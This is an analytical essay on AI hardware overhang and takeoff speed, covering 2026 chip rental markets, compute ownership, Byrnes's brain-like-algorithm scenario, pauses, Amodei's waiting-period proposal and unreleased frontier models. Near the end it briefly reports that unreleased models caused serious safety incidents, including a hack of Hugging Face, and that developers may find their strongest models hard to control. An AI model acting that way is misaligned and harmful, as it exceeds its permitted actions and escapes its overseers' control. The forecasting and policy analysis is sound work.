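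Old chips became more valuable too. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, reports that rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, began to rise sharply. AI chips were usually expected to be worth using for three to five years before newer ones replaced them, but there was enough demand to fill every available chip. The essay also cites a forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026, and 69% in 2027.

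Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. If that is right, the ratio of demand to capacity roughly triples each year, and no surplus could build up.

However, it is much less clear how heavily the chips are used now. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens per second. It judged that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could handle all of this traffic with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, as long as contexts were short or medium. The traffic probably needed even less of the capacity than the estimate suggests, because such counts usually include the text that models read. If eight in every nine tokens are input, as Epoch AI assumes for Google, the models were writing about 560 million tokens per second, or 3% of the 20 billion that the chips could produce.

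The other 97% of the capacity was in use, but mostly not for serving the previous model to customers. Many deployed models are larger than Kimi K2.6, long contexts take far more capacity, and providers need spare chips for busy hours. Developers also use much of their hardware for other work, and Heim cites reports that about 60% of leading companies' compute goes to research and development.

### Falling rents in late 2026

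The shortage eased in the autumn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in late November, after years in which the industry assumed demand was unlimited. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news report reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026), gives average prices from actual deals of $6.53 an hour for an H200, down 16% from its November peak, and $10.87 for a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, down 24% from October. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI and rents out chips, cut prices for small clusters by up to about 35%. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s.

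According to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in the price of Nvidia's top GPUs to new supply rather than weaker demand. For most of 2026, cloud companies and large laboratories had tied up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years, so very few were available for shorter periods. Several large projects are about to open, and new US export rules have left about 300 megawatts of capacity, previously rented to foreign customers, in need of tenants.

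The lower prices are still high. Erdil assumed $2 an hour for an H100 in 2025, and the slightly better H200 cost more than three times that in November 2026. If many chips had been idle, prices would probably have fallen much further.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says that rents are falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Tight connections matter most for training very large models. One running instance of a leading model needs only a few dozen chips, so the smaller groups are well suited to running copies. But Musk also said that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent chips to run its own model, Grok, and would consider only GB300s that were already switched on. Small clusters may be easier to find than they were, but even companies that own them are short of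 good chips for immediate use.

### Most chips are outside the leading laboratories

The predecessor reply is weaker on the question of who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute. Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may have used up to another 5%.

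Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's rough guess is that only half of that went to their leading AI laboratories. The five developers with the most compute, including Google's and Meta's laboratories, probably had less than half of the world's total.

Epoch AI did not try to break down the rest exactly. Likely uses include language models from smaller developers, freely available models, image and sound generation, biology, robotics, and choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A human-level AI could not take over this work as a better version of the same programs, but its owner could rent the same chips for something more valuable.

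Some chip users would be hard to outbid. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half its AI chips for recommendation systems, which support its main business. A small company running last year's chatbot would have much less reason to keep its chips if someone offered several times the rent.

### How quickly could a better system take over the chips?

If a human-level AI did $100 worth of work an hour, its owner could outbid existing users for chips as long as each copy of the AI needed fewer than about nine B300s, at November's rent of $10.87 an hour per chip. Current agents need far fewer chips than that. NVIDIA's test results and Li and Bye's comparison of models imply that one GB300 chip can run one to five of the most capable agents. If each agent did as much work in an hour as a person, worth $100, the chip would earn $100 to $500 an hour, or about 9 to 46 times its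 rent.

This calculation also gives the predecessor reply some support. If the previous model had been almost as good, its owner would already have been earning nearly as much per chip and renting every chip available, which would have pushed rents up towards those earnings. Rents just before human-level AI arrives will therefore roughly indicate whether it had a near-equal predecessor. At $11 an hour, the people renting the last available chips get far less from them than a human-level worker would produce. Much of AI's economic value will therefore arrive later, either in gradual steps or in one system's large jump.

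A developer could switch its own chips to the new system almost immediately. If 60% of them had been used for research and the rest for serving customers, it could run 2.5 times as many copies on all its chips as on the customer-serving ones alone. But it would have to stop its experiments, which would be a serious drawback if the copies were meant to do AI research.

Renting chips takes weeks or months. Anthropic reportedly doubled its compute spending from about $3 billion to $6 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. In one agreement, it took over xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But 凤凰网 reports that customers booking a block of 20,000 GB300s in early December would have to wait until February 2027 to use them, and owners cannot easily take back chips promised to someone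 else for five years.

Without an unusually valuable new system, the leading developers' share would grow more slowly. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI supposes that the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and that their compute and the world's keep growing at those rates. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Few chips would then be left to move from weaker uses to a new system.

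The amount a developer can gain this way is also limited. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even if it had taken over all the rest, it could have run only about seven to ten times as many copies.

### How small must the steps be?

Whether a step is small depends on how fast output was already growing. Suppose a developer's chips grow fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, and better algorithms let each unit of compute do three times as much work each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Output then grows 12-fold a year, or nearly doubles every three months. A release that doubles output after three months would roughly keep up with the trend. The table shows how far ahead of the trend larger steps would put the developer.

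| Rise in output at one release | Equivalent progress on the trend | Lead if the last release was three months ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1 month | none |
| 1.9-fold | 3 months | none |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 8 months |
| 100-fold | 22 months | 19 months |
| 1,000-fold | 33 months | 30 months |

The predecessor reply therefore holds quite well if each release raises output only two- or threefold. A tenfold step would put the developer most of a year ahead. Such a step could come from a model that was only 30% better per chip, if it spread quickly from 13% of the available chips to all of them. None of these steps comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but a lead of 19 months would still give other people far less time to prepare than they expected from the trend.

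Recent releases have made small gains on general tests, such as GPT-6 Astra's lead of less than two months on Epoch AI's index. But test scores may not show a jump in useful output. If a laboratory's staff can direct only one in a hundred of the AI workers its chips could run, a slightly better model that needs no direction could raise output 100-fold, even if its scores improved by no more than usual.

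## What could bring an overhang back?

Gradual scaling prevents an overhang only while each system is a small improvement on one that already uses most of the available chips. A new kind of algorithm could break that pattern, because nothing nearly as good would have been running the day before. A pause in AI development could also break it if factories kept making chips. If developers keep their best models to themselves, everyone else may see a sudden jump even though the developers' progress was gradual.

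### A method that needs very little compute

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a modern version of the 2010 argument that late software finds cheap hardware waiting. Steven Byrnes is a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how the brain learns. He argues as follows:

1. Today's language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing. This quickly gives them existing human knowledge, but makes it hard to take them much further.
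2. People can do things that Byrnes thinks language models never will, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help. Some learning algorithm can therefore do these things, and the brain runs it.
3. That algorithm can't be extremely complicated, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome.
4. Researchers will eventually find the algorithm or something like it. Byrnes's guess is that this will take 5 to 25 years.
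5. A single graphics card of the kind people buy for games will then be enough to train a human-level system from scratch and to run it at human speed.

The overhang depends on Byrnes's claim about graphics cards, which he bases on his views about what the brain computes and defends in other writing. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, could perform that many in about 23 days. Byrnes expects researchers to use roughly ten chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

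He also expects that the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents of working AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 is more powerful than a gaming card, so those chips could have run at least 15 million copies. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 200 million by the end of 2028.

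Language models can already run in similar numbers. Li and Bye estimated that the next wave of chips could run 33 million to 171 million of the most capable agents. Byrnes's scenario differs in what the chips would be running the day before the new system arrived. If he is right about the limits of language models, a chip that switched to the new system would go from running an assistant that needs human direction to a worker that needs none. The predecessor reply would then fail even if every chip had already been in use.

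Byrnes also expects the new method to improve very quickly once it does anything impressive. He guesses that getting it from there to far beyond human ability would take researchers 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over at most about two years. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

### Would someone have found it already?

A natural objection is that companies spend billions of dollars on AI, so someone would already have found a method this good. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive many years later than they could have. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also mentions that people were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. His main answer is that the brain proves researchers have yet to discover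 something important about learning.

In 2025, Byrnes also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof in November 2026, made with an unreleased version of Claude. The problem had been open for more than 150 years, so a large reward does not guarantee a quick discovery. But Byrnes had expected language models to remain research tools, in the same class as search engines and programming libraries, and this one did much more.

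If language models can prove the Riemann hypothesis, they may also find the algorithm that Byrnes has in mind. The discovery would then probably come from one of the companies with the most models and chips. Byrnes replies that he doesn't much care who finds the algorithm, because he is concerned about what happens afterwards.

In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would plateau. He compared them to chess programs, which keep getting better at chess without becoming good at everything else. He still expected them to struggle in areas that no person had explored. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict that prediction, at least for mathematics. His test of building a company without help is much harder, and the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in November still fell short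 of the standard for an employee.

### Would weaker versions come first?

A long reply under *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new method may arrive but disputes that it would start far above earlier systems. The reply argues that researchers will have an inefficient version first and could combine it with language models, so its early gains would add to existing trends. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman system on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

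The commenter also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished system. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers needed years to get from that core to current models. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human skill.

Byrnes prefers to compare his scenario with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled person was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra research. The commenter uses the same family of programs to estimate that going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times the compute. In Go, each tenfold increase in compute improved the program by about two to four standard deviations of human skill. A skilled player is perhaps two standard deviations above the middle, and a strongly superhuman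 program would be about 7.5 above it.

For AI in general, the commenter expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute at the level of top experts. At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. If the method first matched a skilled person on ten H100s, the climb would take nearly 400,000 H100s, or about 3% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could happen on hardware that already exists. If the first working version instead needed a whole large data centre, developers would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms.

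Another commenter argues that because natural selection works in small steps, each feature of the brain must have been useful when it appeared. So if the brain relies on 20 separate innovations, researchers might find a few of them, build something moderately useful, and need years to find the rest. A further reply points out that copying works differently from inventing. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

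Byrnes thinks anyone who expects a smooth transition has to name an obstacle that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it from superhuman ability through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. The first commenter suggests inefficiency, since the early system might need 1,000 times as much compute as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take a while.

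### Starting where language models stop

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors of *AI 2027*, answers people who think a new method is so far away that they need not worry about AI. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form:

chance that the next breakthrough comes within *w* years = *w* ÷ (*w* + years since the last one)

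The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. The rule is crude, but its estimates are not far from Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years.

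Alexander expects the first systems built with the new method to be about as capable as the last language models, so there would be no jump. In his view, laboratories have little reason to risk trying anything else while larger language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already knew about, and scaling would then continue at about the same rate.

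But he also observes that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because companies had to scale up, and they have now done so. A laboratory that found a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. People would then not have years to get used to weak versions, as they did with the transformer. The essay is therefore more reassuring about where a new method would start than about how fast it would improve.

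Small groups could also skip the stages that Alexander describes. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a training run with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, about 3 × 10²³ operations, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030. Training GPT-3 took about the same number of operations and cost an estimated $5 million in 2020. Many more people can now afford to test unusual ideas at that scale.

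### Would the waiting chips suit it?

Chip makers designed today's AI hardware for large multiplications in which nearby data arrive in a predictable order. A brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, many of them over long distances, and uses them in a less regular pattern. One commenter argues that the number of connections a machine can follow per second would be a better measure than arithmetic. According to figures the commenter got from OpenAI's o3 but had not checked, an H100 can follow about 200 billion connections a second, and matching a brain would take about 5,000 modern chips.

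The table shows how much the size of the overhang depends on this question, using the 15 million H100-equivalents of late 2025.

| Assumption | H100s per copy | Copies the world's chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate, rounded up to a whole H100 | 1 | 15 million |
| First version runs 1,000 times less efficiently | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| o3's figure for following a brain's connections | 5,000 | 3,000 |

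Three thousand copies would be valuable, but the leading AI companies already employ more people than that. The o3 estimate is for a machine that follows every connection in a brain, while Byrnes expects a program that learns as well as a brain without copying each part. The estimates from Moravec and from Sandberg and Bostrom differed for the same reason. Nobody can settle the question before the algorithm exists, but its discoverers would presumably test their ideas on the chips they had, which would make them more likely to find a method that runs well on those chips.

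### How past overhangs ended

Chess and GPT-3 each provide a rough measure of how much unused potential hardware can hold, and of how quickly people used it.

In the Stockfish chess tests, better software gave about the same gain as 100 times more compute. But programmers found the improvements over roughly two decades, and no single idea accounted for the whole gain, so a large overhang existed for years without causing a large jump.

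With GPT-3, the unused potential was money for training. In his 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones estimated that there was room for about 400-fold growth, and he expected projects around 100 times larger than GPT-3 within months. GPT-4 used about 65 times as many training operations as GPT-3, and OpenAI trained it mostly in 2022. Jones was roughly right about the size of the gap, but closing most of it took about two years because companies had to buy chips, connect them and learn how to use them.

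A method like the one Byrnes expects would differ from both cases. The hardware would already be running, unlike the clusters that companies had to build after GPT-3, and the improvement might come from one idea instead of hundreds. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that each year, better algorithms triple the work a chip can do. At that rate, ordinary progress would take a little over four years to produce a 100-fold improvement.

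### Does a pause build up an overhang?

In a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the overhang as a reason to develop AGI soon. He wrote that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because less surplus compute would have built up. By the same reasoning, a pause in AI development could be dangerous, because chips would accumulate while nobody trained new models, and the first model after the pause could use all of them at once.

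For a pause to create an overhang, factories must keep making chips, and someone must keep paying for them even though no better models are coming. The overhang grows faster if researchers also keep finding better algorithms without using them in new models. A pause that covered chip production and algorithm research would add almost nothing to it.

The next table shows how much more work a model could do on its first day if a pause had delayed it. The first column assumes that investors stop increasing their budgets and that compute per dollar grows at its old rate, doubling every two years. The second assumes that the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. The third adds the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms.

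| Delay | Fixed budget, cheaper chips | Chip supply keeps growing | Chips and algorithms keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.01 times | 1.04 times | 1.08 times |
| 60 days | 1.06 times | 1.16 times | 1.4 times |
| 90 days | 1.09 times | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 7.5 times |
| 5 years | 5.7 times | 98 times | 24,000 times |

The five-year figures in the last two columns are unlikely without better models to attract investment. The table also overstates the jump if companies keep running existing models on the new chips during the pause.

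A long pause would still make the next training run much larger. If chip supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year, then after about four and a half years a developer could use 65 times as much compute as in its last run, the same increase as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People would skip all the models in between. A gradual restart, with a legal limit on how much larger each training run could be, would avoid most of that jump.

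Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares oppose using the overhang as a reason to hurry. The online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* with several objections:

- An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, soon leading to a thousand faster and smarter AIs. Using up the hardware early would then not keep progress gradual. A modern data centre draws as much power as a small city, while a person runs on about as much as a large light bulb, so there is plenty of room for greater efficiency.
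- If training needs more compute than running, each finished training run leaves a cluster free to run many copies, however quickly developers scale up.
- Nobody knows how to make AI reliably care about what its designers want, and producing smarter AIs sooner doesn't solve that problem.
- Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which undermines his stated reason for hurrying.

The objection about efficiency is strong if AI can do most AI research, but it also applies after a pause, when the same AI would have even more chips. The point about free training clusters omits that they could also have run the previous model. Altman's building programme does conflict with his argument, since anyone worried about surplus compute could also build fewer chips. None of this refutes the narrower claim that a pause with uninterrupted chip production adds to the surplus. Yudkowsky and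 Soares consider time to solve the safety problem more important than the surplus.

### What would a wait of 60 to 90 days add?

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a much smaller interruption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for legal speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without restraint. The proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for the company's own AI research.

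Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, committing not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the 14 days after training (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Amodei said that the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*). Anthropic is also postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

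A waiting period after each new AI model adds little to an overhang, because research and chip use continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

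At the 2.5-fold yearly rate, the world's AI compute would grow about 1.4-fold during those 126 days. The first superhuman system would therefore have about 40% more chips available than without the rule. With the 14-day wait, it would have about 10% more. Both increases are small next to the thousandfold surplus in the 2010 argument's worked example.

The wait matters more when AI progress is faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days covers as much progress as four to six months did before. Developers would not lose all of it, since the previous model would still be helping. But OpenAI recently released a successor to GPT-6 Astra in less than three months, so a 90-day wait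 could end just as the next model was ready, and the company's researchers would then be working with a model a generation behind its best one.

Longer delays bring back the problem of surplus chips. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. The pause would stop algorithms from improving, but chips would still pile up unless the agreement also covered them.

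### Jumps that only outsiders see

Progress that is gradual inside a company can seem sudden to everyone else. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

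The sources gave no measure of the gap, and employees who worry about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied in its reply that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The mathematical results also show that the gap exists. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the Riemann proof came from an unreleased Claude.

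Suppose a developer's best model improves by 3.5 points every three months on Epoch AI's general index, which matches the recent trend of 14 points a year. If it releases every model, the public sees four small steps in a year, but if it releases only the latest model at the end of the year, the public sees one step of 14 points. By AI Impacts' measure, this is not a discontinuity, because a year has passed and the new model is where the trend predicted. But people outside the company never saw the three intermediate models that would have shown them what was coming.

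The result changes if the hidden models speed up the developer's own research. At twice the old pace, the hidden model would be 28 points ahead after a year. That is two years of progress in one, so the public would see a discontinuity of one year, though the company's staff would have watched the pace pick up over several months.

A developer that withheld a human-level model for a few months could also use the time to make it cheaper to run and to get more chips. The cost of running AI at a newly reached level of capability has recently fallen by about two-thirds in the first three months. The public's first human-level AI would then be cheaper and available in more copies than it had been inside the company.

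The size of the jump the public sees also depends on what other developers do. If one company withheld its models while its rivals kept releasing theirs, the rivals' models would fill most of the gap. The jump would be largest if all the leading companies withheld their models, which becomes more likely if they all find their strongest models hard to control. According to Mills, some people favour a middle course, in which companies keep the models private but sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then see some of the progress without direct access to the models.

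An unreleased model can also affect people outside the company that built it. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Amodei's proposals would let at least some outsiders follow a company's progress on unreleased models. They include embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with them. Long before a release, evaluators could tell a government how strong a hidden model was and how quickly its successors were improving.

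They would be much less useful in the scenario Byrnes describes. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a human-level system once the method was known. He also thinks the system might reach superhuman ability while its inventors were still testing it, before they had used it even inside their own organisation.
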